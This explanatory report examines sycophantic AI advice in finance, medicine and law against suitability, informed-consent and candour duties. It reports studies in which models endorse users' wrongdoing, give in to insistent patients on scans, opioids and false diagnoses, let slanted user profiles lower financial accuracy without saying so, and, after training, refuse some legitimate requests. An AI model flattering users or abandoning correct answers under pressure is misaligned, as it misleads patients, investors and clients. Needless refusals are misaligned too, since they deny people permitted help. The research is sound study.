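# Sycophantic AI advice and existing professional duties in finance, medicine and law

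## What is sycophantic advice, and which professional duties does it touch?

In AI research, sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want, when that wish should not affect the answer. Researchers have studied it mainly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People take questions about money, illness and legal disputes to these chatbots, and professionals use the same models in their work. Human advisers in those fields have legal duties that limit how far they may tell clients what they want to hear. Financial advisers must recommend products that fit the client, doctors must explain the risks of a treatment before the patient agrees to it, and lawyers must give their honest view of a case. Legislators, regulators and judges shaped those duties with human advisers in mind, and lawyers now disagree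 about how well the duties work when the advice comes from a sycophantic AI system.

### What counts as sycophancy

A 63-year-old man asks a chatbot whether to move his pension savings into a single technology share, and adds that he has a really good feeling about the company. Good advice depends on facts such as his age, debts and other income, but his good feeling is not evidence about the share. The chatbot's answer is sycophantic if it recommends the purchase when he mentions the feeling and advises against it when he doesn't.

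Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, a post about legal advice from chatbots, draws the same distinction between relevant facts and objectives, which should affect the answer, and the conclusion the user hopes for, which should not. Objectives count because professional advice does depend on some of the client's wishes. A financial adviser has to ask how much risk a client is willing to take, a surgeon has to ask what the patient cares about, and a lawyer's client decides whether to settle a lawsuit. A client can express both an objective and a hoped-for conclusion in one sentence ("I'm comfortable with risk, so this is fine for me, right?"), and many of the hard cases probably start that way.

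Researchers have not settled on a definition. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found the term hard to separate from ordinary personalisation. A more practical split concerns whether the user has to be wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. That is easy to measure, but a lot of professional advice has no answer key. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions instead:

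1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a hope or a claim to expertise.
2. The response moves towards that cue.
3. The move makes the answer worse as reasoning, for instance because it leaves a premise unexamined or an alternative unmentioned.

An answer can meet all three conditions without containing a false statement. This wider definition suits professional duties better, since an omitted risk can harm a client as much as an invented fact. However, somebody has to judge what "worse" means, and Li and colleagues have tested their conditions on only 48 items.

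Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and a system that objects by reflex has a separate defect. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), therefore measures sycophancy by first labeling whether the user's claim deserves support and then checking whether the model supported it. Plain error is also different from sycophancy. A model that gives everybody the same wrong filing deadline may do great damage, but the mistake does not depend on what the user hopes to hear, and the developer can fix it with better information. That fix does little for a model that has the right answer but abandons it when the user seems disappointed.

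A chatbot can be warm, even when giving bad news, without being sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of warmth and endorsement in an experiment with 804 people. Each participant imagined being at fault in a personal dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or did not, in either a warm or a machine-like style. Endorsement made people much surer that they were in the right. The style made no significant difference, so even a cold reply can flatter. Developers may find warmth and sycophancy harder to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and co-authors in which training models to be warmer could lower their accuracy and make them more sycophantic. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, also describes emotional support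 turning into endorsement of whatever the user believes.

Some researchers object to the word "sycophantic". A sycophant flatters to gain something, and *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that a language model has no interests and so cannot be one. The objection makes little legal difference, because suitability and negligence depend on the advice and the care taken in giving it, whatever the motive. Self-interest does matter for fiduciaries, but the relevant interest is that of the company that trained or deployed the model.

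### Why it arises

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of the scores come from people, or from a "reward model", a second system that predicts what people would prefer. If raters like agreement, the model becomes more likely to agree.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when that drift happens. In the idealised training they analyse, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises. Under light optimisation, agreement with false beliefs rises when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To test how often this happens, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the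 user leans towards a wrong answer, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Preference training therefore need not make a model more sycophantic, but it can do so on a large minority of questions.

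OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released the update. The company began to withdraw it within days.

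The Meta study complicates this account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human preferences and found that the preferred answer was usually no more agreeable than the rejected one. The margin in favour of agreeable answers was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was apt. An exception was when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where the margin was 23.4 points.

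The same study found a stronger effect at the moment of use. Across 14 models, placing a profile of an invented user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This matters for financial firms because suitability rules require them to build a profile of each client before recommending anything.

Commercial targets also encourage sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges its product by ratings and return visits has little reason to remove the behaviour. It is much less clear whether companies keep it knowingly. OpenAI's account describes a mistake. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of US consumer protection agencies listed what outsiders would need to learn, including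 whether executives' pay depends on daily messages per user and whether companies have tested how flattery affects paid subscriptions.

### The duties

Clients liked agreeable advisers long before chatbots existed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, contrasts the validation users get from them with a therapist's willingness to challenge a patient. One user wished the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more". Professional rules exist partly because clients do not always reward advisers who are willing to challenge them.

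In finance, suitability is the duty to recommend only what fits the client's circumstances, aims and ability to bear loss. The adviser has to find these out before recommending anything, and a client's enthusiasm does not make an unsuitable recommendation suitable.

The best-interest duty requires advisers to put the client's interest ahead of their own when making recommendations. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest imposes it on brokers who make recommendations to retail customers, and UK and EU investment rules contain a general duty to act in line with the client's best interests. Under this duty, unlike suitability, it matters what the firm gains from giving the client a pleasing answer.

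Fiduciary duty is the duty of loyalty and care that people owe when they are entrusted to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf. Trustees, lawyers and US investment advisers owe it, but ordinary sellers do not. A fiduciary may not let a private interest influence their advice without the client's informed agreement.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, which means the patient agrees to treatment after learning the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. In UK law, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, or this particular patient, would find it significant. Some US states use a similar test, while others base the standard on what doctors customarily disclose. Reassurance that plays down a serious risk can undermine consent even when every sentence in it is true.

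In UK healthcare, a duty of candour also requires providers and clinicians to tell a patient openly when care has caused or may have caused harm. Organisations owe this duty under regulation, and individual clinicians owe it under their professional codes.

A lawyer's duty of independent judgement comes closest of these duties to a direct ban on sycophancy. It requires an honest view of the client's position, uninfluenced by other people's interests or the client's own hopes. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, pair this duty with a duty to give candid advice. The official commentary adds that lawyers should not hold back because the client will find the advice unpalatable.

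### Four meanings of "candour"

Lawyers and regulators use the word "candour" for four different obligations, so people who demand "candid AI" can switch from one to another without anyone noticing.

| Meaning | Who owes it to whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient about harm | UK healthcare providers and clinicians, to patients | Say openly that care went wrong or may have done, and apologise |
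| Frank advice | Lawyers, to clients | Give an honest assessment, welcome or not |
| Honesty to a court | Lawyers, to judges and tribunals | Make no false statements, and disclose binding authority even when it hurts the client |
| A fiduciary's disclosure | Trustees, company directors and some advisers, to the people they serve | Reveal conflicts of interest and the facts that matter to a decision |

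Only the duty to give frank advice prohibits flattery itself. The UK duty of candour to patients applies once an incident has occurred during care, so a chatbot that wrongly tells someone a lump is harmless does not fall under it merely because the answer was soothing. The duty of honesty to a court becomes relevant when a flattering analysis is used in a filing. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, has consulted on the use of AI in preparing court documents, and New Law Journal reports that one of the questions is whether lawyers' existing duties to the court are enough. A fiduciary's duty of disclosure could cover a company that trained its model to hold users' attention and did not tell them, but only if the company were already a fiduciary.

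### Three situations

Which of these duties applies, and to whom, depends on who is talking to the AI.

In the simplest case, a professional consults an AI, as when a doctor asks whether a diagnosis looks right or a solicitor asks whether an argument holds. If the AI is sycophantic, it flatters the professional, and the patient or client receives the result second-hand. The duty stays with the professional. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of a draft statement on English law, describes it as a duty to use reasonable skill and care in choosing and supervising the AI and verifying its output.

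In other cases, a regulated firm offers an AI to its clients, as when a broker puts an assistant into its trading app. The firm owes the duties that come with its licence, but they are hard to apply to thousands of conversations that no employee has read.

Often, though, a member of the public asks a general-purpose chatbot. One in four chatbot conversations touches on health and wellness, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). There may be no licence, client relationship or professional involved. Much then depends on the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not.

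### Are these systems "largely ungoverned"?

The central disagreement is over a claim by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts. Its report, released on 1 July 2026, described AI systems "rewarded for validation rather than accuracy or care" as "largely ungoverned".

Six days later the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement that supports the opposite view. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports its work, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, but it carries weight. In Freshfields' summary of the reasoning, an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable,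 so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it, and English law can generally allocate that responsibility without a new regime for AI. On this view, existing duties already apply to AI because they do not depend on the technology used.

The panel's claim is narrower than the phrase suggests. It appears in a passage about persuasion and emotional attachment, next to an account of AI companions and suicide, and the panel cites no source for it. Two pages later, the panel says that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. It also considers existing medical regulation suitable for diagnostic AI built for a single task, and asks for guardrails against the accidental clinical use of general-purpose AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises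 the report for defining AI without reference to the people who develop and train it. The same criticism applies here, because duties bind people and companies, and calling a *system* ungoverned does not specify who has escaped which duty.

The Taskforce's confidence also has limits. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports its conclusion that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and that businesses cannot escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information. Developers of general-purpose models, however, will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. This leaves people who ask a chatbot directly with the least protection, and the panel's complaint is most plausible in their case. Much may depend on what counts as "unforeseeable", since a developer that has publicly described its own model's sycophancy will struggle to argue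 that it did not expect the behaviour.

The statement also deals with private claims under English law, which usually begin after someone has suffered a loss. A regulator's power to inspect a product before release is separate, and a system can be subject to private claims even if no regulator uses that power. The disagreement over each duty is therefore about whether it binds anyone when an AI flatters a client, and whether anyone enforces it before the client acts on the advice.

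## How often do AI systems tell people seeking advice what they want to hear?

Published rates of sycophancy run from 0% to 100%. They depend on the model, the question, how hard the user pushes and what the researchers count as giving in, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. Most of the tests use simulated users, and many cover models that developers have since replaced.

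### Everyday advice

In the same project as their experiment on warm and machine-like replies, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They had already released results for 11 models in October 2025, so the systems tested are more than a year old.

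On 3,027 open-ended questions about personal matters, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average is given as 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, because the charts label each model with its difference from the human rate. The models would then have endorsed the action about 87% of the time. The project's headline claim that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do is easy to misread for the same reason. The models' rate leaves out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the action, and for a typical model only 885 replies did either.

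The other two sets of questions were less ambiguous. One contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected only posts where the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly, so the human endorsement rate is 0% by design. The models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of these posts. The other set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

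The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when people only imagined the dispute. Across the experiments that compared the two kinds of chatbot, people trusted the sycophantic one 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

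In another of the experiments, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others believed that an AI had. The first group trusted the writer more, but the endorsement swayed both groups about equally. Rules that require telling clients they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to protect them from its flattery.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap in people's confidence came from flattery raising it and how much from criticism lowering it. The comparison is still useful for professional duties, because an adviser who approves when they ought to object is replacing disapproval with approval. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm", but they studied personal disputes, where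 a human adviser would usually owe no professional duty either.

### Investment advice

Fraud is a clearer test of sycophancy than personal disputes because there is a right answer. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) predicted that models would soften their warnings to investors who were already keen, but found that they did not. In 3,360 conversations, seven models from 2024 and 2025 advised on 12 investments, ranging from index funds to schemes promising 40% a year with no volatility. The user opened half of the conversations by asking for an honest assessment and was already enthusiastic in the other half. The user could then pressure the model over two rounds.

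No model endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first answer. Warnings averaged about 4.6 out of 5 in strength and were very slightly stronger for the enthusiasts. Under later pressure, models switched to endorsing the investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations. Powdthavee gave the same advisory task to 1,201 American adults, who initially endorsed 13 to 14% of the frauds. Of those who had given a warning, 16 to 26% said they dropped it under pressure, compared with 0 to 8% for the models. The participants were reasonably literate about money but were not licensed advisers.

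The result is encouraging about fraud but leaves most questions about suitability open, because most unsuitable recommendations involve lawful products. The models were cautious about nearly all lawful products. They endorsed the safe, legitimate funds 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human participants, and almost never endorsed the riskier legitimate products. This general caution would also lead them to endorse few fraudulent investments.

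GPT-4o mini also did worse than the average. Its warnings fell by 2.3 points on the five-point scale after the first push, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. The deployer's instructions also mattered. When Powdthavee added standing instructions to maximise user satisfaction, every reply still contained a warning, but the warnings were 0.44 points weaker.

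Models did much worse when the user's preference appeared in background information than when the user contradicted them directly. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI vendor Writer, tested eight models from the second half of 2025 on questions about company filings. GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly, both with no pressure and after a user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the researchers supplied a profile of the user that leaned against the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 71% when the user contradicted it, and to 24% with the profile. Profiles containing harmless preferences, such as a liking for short answers, had little effect.

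On a second test, in which the models had to find the documents themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with the slanted profile as without it, while the other seven models did worse. The models often did not mention the profile's influence. On the first test, about three-quarters of GPT-5.2's wrong answers did not acknowledge it. Accuracy partly recovered when another model removed the slanted material beforehand.

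Some of these "errors" are debatable. One profile said that the user's team calculated a payment ratio with its own simplified formula, and an assistant that uses that formula is arguably doing its job. Another described an analyst who had complained about AI tools that reported a higher growth rate and could reject such tools, which is much closer to pressure. The users were also financial analysts rather than retail clients. Still, the finding is in the same direction as the Meta study's result on user profiles.

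### How human advisers behave

Licensed advisers are not a very demanding standard for judging AI advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different portfolios to meet financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that were profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others, such as those made up of index funds with very low fees, ran against the advisers' interests. The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the profitable ones. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees on clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

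These advisers went along with clients when that suited them, but disagreed when they could make money by doing so. That is a conflict of interest, which the best-interest duty targets directly, whereas a sycophantic model may agree even when nobody earns a fee from the answer. The study also began in 2008, before Regulation Best Interest took effect in 2020, according to ideas42's *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry*, an account by a group that helped to organise it.

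The audit can't show whether AI is better or worse than a licensed adviser, because nobody tested both with the same clients and portfolios. Powdthavee's comparison uses identical cases, but with lay people rather than licensed advisers. Together, the two studies suggest only that AI shouldn't be compared with a perfectly independent human adviser.

### Medical advice

Some of the highest rates come from medicine. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that wrongly treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, similar to asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went along with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B went along with 47, and the larger Llama 3 70B refused 21. The researchers had already shown that the models could match the names, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain these results.

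Two changes made the models refuse more illogical requests. When Chen and colleagues used a prompt that allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. It then refused all 100 such requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training examples, up from 12. However, the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and a trained Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider that a reasonable balance, but patients with legitimate requests might disagree.

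These models date from 2023 and 2024, and complying with one muddled request is different from giving way to a patient who insists. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models responded to insistent patients in October 2025, using 1,425 simulated emergency department visits. In each visit, another model played a patient who spent ten exchanges demanding something the guidelines advised against. The model playing the doctor had those guidelines in its instructions.

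On average, models agreed to 44% of requests for a CT scan for a headache, 38% of requests for antibiotics for a sinus infection and 27% of requests for opioids for back pain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 mini refused every request, and Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to all of them. GPT-5 refused every opioid and antibiotic request but ordered the scan in 52% of cases. Peng and colleagues suspect that models respond more to vivid harms such as addiction than to diffuse ones such as radiation and needless follow-up tests, but their experiment could not test this. Two physicians who read 95 of the transcripts agreed almost entirely with the automated grading.

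Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, followed the failure turn by turn. They wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, such as that a worrying symptom can wait, and becomes more insistent over five messages. Across 20 models, the share of replies that agreed with the unsafe belief changed as follows:

| Message | What the patient does | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
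|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question and reveals the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Appeals to personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says that friends and family agree | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

At the third message, 46% of replies were ambiguous, so the dip there shows little recovery. The averages cover four versions of the models' instructions, two of which included a warning against sycophancy. With plain instructions, 58% of all replies were unsafe, and adding the warning cut that to 44%. Most of the 20 models were open-weight systems, many of them small, so the averages are a poor guide to the leading commercial chatbots. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, but it still gave at least one unsafe reply in half of its conversations.

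In the newest of the medical tests, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a different condition for three turns without adding any symptoms. Because the medical facts stayed the same, the test separates flattery from other kinds of instability. It comes close to measuring preference sensitivity, which is how far an answer changes when only the user's apparent wish changes.

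The models adopted the patient's false diagnosis in 23% of conversations on average, and in 32% when it resembled the correct one. Among the free models that many people would use, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 11% of those harder cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. Some models also accepted diseases the researchers had invented. Gemma 3 27B did so half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna rarely and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

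In one control condition, the patient expressed doubt but named no disease, and models still changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. Only patients who claimed to have a rare disease and a history of dismissal by doctors caused more changes. Much of what looks like agreement with the patient may therefore be a tendency to abandon any answer that someone questions. This is still a concern, because the patient may end up with a third diagnosis that nobody proposed and the facts do not support.

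### Legal advice

The evidence on legal advice is thinner. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated clients based on 461 Chinese and US court cases. Each client tells the story as one party to the case believed it, while the researchers withhold the court's findings. A model interviews the client for up to ten turns and writes a legal memo, and then a panel of other models grades its work.

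The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Its memos covered 84% of the relevant facts but handled only 58% of them correctly. Correct handling includes, for instance, treating a disputed claim as disputed. Zhang and colleagues interpret this kind of gap as a sign of sycophancy, because the model has accepted the client's story without testing it.

In one of their cases, a client believed that an employer had underpaid wages by withholding performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions and wrote a memo that was entirely faithful to the conversation. But it built the case on the client's theory without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, and it scored zero on the legal issues that mattered. A supervising lawyer who checked the memo only against the interview notes would have found nothing wrong.

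However, the gap is weaker evidence than the medical rates. A model could mishandle a disputed fact because it defers to the client or because it is bad at law. To help tell these apart, the benchmark would need a second version of each case in which the client hopes for the opposite result, and it has none. Its leaderboard also has no score for human lawyers, who sometimes also believe their clients too readily.

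Clients who challenged the model reduced its performance relatively little, unlike the patients who did so in the medical tests. Performance fell most with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk. One such client gave evasive answers about a photograph and an online report, and Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the client's claim. Tests that rely on pushback would miss this kind of failure, and quiet, anxious clients are probably among those who most need a lawyer's independent judgement.

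### Why the results differ

Two medical tests from August 2026 gave very different results for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave at least one unsafe reply in 78% of its conversations with the insistent patients in Joy and Farhan's test. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), it gave up its correct answers to medical questions only 0.4% of the time when challenged. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the second test, which might have helped its score, although its grades closely matched human ones. But Qwen2.5 72B had a similar gap between the two tests, at 96% and 9%.

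Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the models were pressed. Ping and colleagues challenged each answer once, whereas Joy and Farhan's patients kept pushing for four messages and ended by demanding agreement. The questions differed too. Ping and colleagues used 500 factual questions from US government health websites, whose answers are easier to defend than advice about whether a particular patient can safely stay at home. They found that how often models gave in varied more between questions than between models, so the choice of questions can greatly change a benchmark's headline rate.

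The timing of a false claim also affects how often models accept it. In 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, Ping and colleagues found sycophancy in 2.5% of replies when the false claim came with the original question and in 7.0% when it came as a challenge to a correct answer, though they note that an earlier study, SycEval, found the opposite pattern. Fake evidence made models more likely to accept a false claim in the first message but less likely to accept it as a later challenge, perhaps because they checked the evidence more closely once they had an answer to compare it with.

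More worryingly, when the challenger claimed to be a physician, the odds that the model would abandon a correct answer were 2.6 times as high as for a layperson. A doctor who uses AI to catch mistakes may therefore get less resistance than a patient would. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions helped only modestly once a user pushed back, reducing the rate from 7.8% to 6.3%, so connecting a hospital's chatbot to reliable medical sources does not by itself solve the problem.

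Researchers also count different things as giving in. Powdthavee did not count a reply as an endorsement if it told the investor to verify the scheme or consult a professional first. Joy and Farhan counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all, even with caveats. Manoranjan and colleagues' average of 23% covers only cases where the model adopted the patient's own diagnosis. It rises to 43% if any change of leading diagnosis counts.

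Newer models are not reliably better. The two recent commercial models in Manoranjan and colleagues' test were among the least likely to adopt a false diagnosis. But in the emergency department simulations, GPT-5 Mini gave in five times as often as the older GPT-4.1 Nano, and in Joy and Farhan's test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst despite being one of the newer models. A deployer can't assume that an upgrade will fix the behaviour, or that a good score in one field will carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score in the emergency department simulations, yet its accuracy on financial questions fell substantially when it received a slanted profile.

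### Evidence of harm

Flattery can change what people think and intend to do. The best evidence still comes from Cheng and colleagues, because they randomly assigned people to receive sycophantic or critical replies. In one analysis of messages that participants then wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. The researchers did not track whether friendships ended or later decisions got worse.

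None of the financial, medical or legal tests involved a real client who acted on the advice. They measure the advice itself, and lost accuracy is the closest they come to measuring its consequences. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test on exam-style cases, the models' accuracy fell by between 11 and 32 percentage points after three turns of insistence on a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Even Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 12 points each. A patient given the wrong diagnosis might still see a doctor who caught the mistake, but nobody knows how often that happens.

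Manoranjan and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report about Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI convinced Riley that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI's account, but Riley still refused treatment. By the time he relented it was too late, and he died of the cancer. The case shows that correct advice from several doctors may not be enough to undo an AI's influence, but it can't show how common such deaths are or whether Riley would have accepted treatment without the chatbot.

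Warnings may not be enough. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and co-authors in which labels about sycophancy changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

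## Would flattering advice break the suitability and best-interest rules for financial firms?

Flattering advice would usually break suitability and best-interest rules if the flattery changes what the firm recommends. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all require a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances, and a client's eagerness to buy something changes very few of those. The answer is less certain when a firm's AI encourages a client without quite recommending anything, or when it flatters clients because the firm profits if they keep coming back.

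A firm that gives investment advice wholly or partly through an automated system remains responsible for assessing suitability under the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The FCA Handbook's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* contains the main suitability rules for this advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, takes a similar position. Its 2024 statement for firms that serve retail investors, *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also covers employees who use outside tools such as ChatGPT, even without their managers' knowledge. If an adviser pastes a client's details into a chatbot and adopts the answer, any sycophancy in it becomes part of the firm's advice.

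### What a recommendation has to satisfy

Regulation Best Interest, the US rule for brokers' recommendations to retail customers, contains no definition of "best interest". As the law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2025) explains, a broker complies by meeting four obligations, which cover disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. Flattery mostly concerns the care obligation. Under the text in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, from the online edition of US federal rules, a broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to:

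1. understand the risks, rewards and costs, and have good grounds for thinking that the recommendation could suit at least some retail customers;
2. have good grounds for thinking that it is in this particular customer's best interest and does not put the broker's interest first;
3. make sure that a series of recommended trades is not excessive when taken together.

A speculative share may well suit some customers, depending on their investment profile, which includes age, financial situation and needs, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. An AI that gives too much weight to a customer's enthusiasm will misjudge suitability. The limit on excessive trading matters for customers who enjoy trading, because an AI can praise each new idea until the trades taken together make no sense.

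The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, has an older suitability rule, Rule 2111, with a similar three-part structure. Since 2020 the rule has not applied to recommendations that Regulation Best Interest covers, so it now applies mainly to customers such as companies and institutions.

US investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They must advise in the client's best interest and either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this duty and Regulation Best Interest. According to an SEC staff bulletin, the fiduciary duty covers an adviser's entire relationship with a client, while Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation.

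UK and EU suitability rules both derive from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, which the UK adopted before it left the EU. A firm must ask about the client's knowledge, experience, finances and objectives, and its recommendation must match both the client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses. Risk tolerance is how much risk the client is willing to take, while ability to bear losses is how much they could afford to lose. A client with small savings may be willing to take large risks but unable to bear the losses.

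UK firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which has been in force since 2023 and requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. ABI's *Consumer Duty*, a guide from the insurers' trade body, lists three general rules: act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Unlike the suitability rules, the Duty applies even when a firm makes no recommendation. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) applies it to individual conversations, including a firm's answers to questions from people who are not yet customers.

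### A pension in one share

A single case makes the rules easier to compare. A 62-year-old client has a pension worth £180,000 and few other savings, and she wants to put 80% of the pension (£144,000) into one share. If the share price halves, she loses £72,000, or 40% of her pension, and the remaining £108,000 would have to grow by two-thirds to recover the loss.

The firm's AI first gives her a risk score of 3 out of 10 and advises against the purchase. She replies that she is braver than the questionnaire suggests and doesn't want to miss her chance. The AI apologises, raises her score to 8 and recommends the share. The firm then has to justify the recommendation under whichever of these rules apply to it:

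| Rule | Does it apply? | What the firm has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest | Yes, if the firm is a US broker | Why the purchase is in her best interest, given her whole profile |
| FINRA Rule 2111 | No, because Regulation Best Interest covers the recommendation | Nothing further |
| Advisers Act fiduciary duty | Yes, if the firm is a US investment adviser | Why the purchase is in her best interest, and how the firm dealt with any conflict of interest |
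| UK and EU suitability rules | Yes, if the firm gives investment advice there | Why the purchase matches both her risk tolerance and her ability to bear losses |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes, even if the AI had stopped short of a recommendation | What the firm did to avoid foreseeable harm and support her objectives |

On these facts, the firm would probably break every rule that applies to it. The recommendation is the most visible mistake, but the flattery could have started much earlier.

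A client who is keen to buy may find questions about debts and living costs tiresome, and a sycophantic AI may skip them to keep the conversation pleasant. A UK firm must not make a recommendation without the information it needs, and it must not encourage clients to withhold that information. The firm may generally rely on what a client says, unless it knows or ought to know that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete.

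The words "ought to know" are useful when an AI has run the conversation, because it is hard to say what a firm knew if no employee read the conversation. They are missing from the FCA Handbook's *COBS 9 Suitability (including basic advice)*, a separate chapter that covers matters such as drawing an income from a personal pension. Under that chapter, a firm can rely on the client's information unless it is actually aware of a problem with it.

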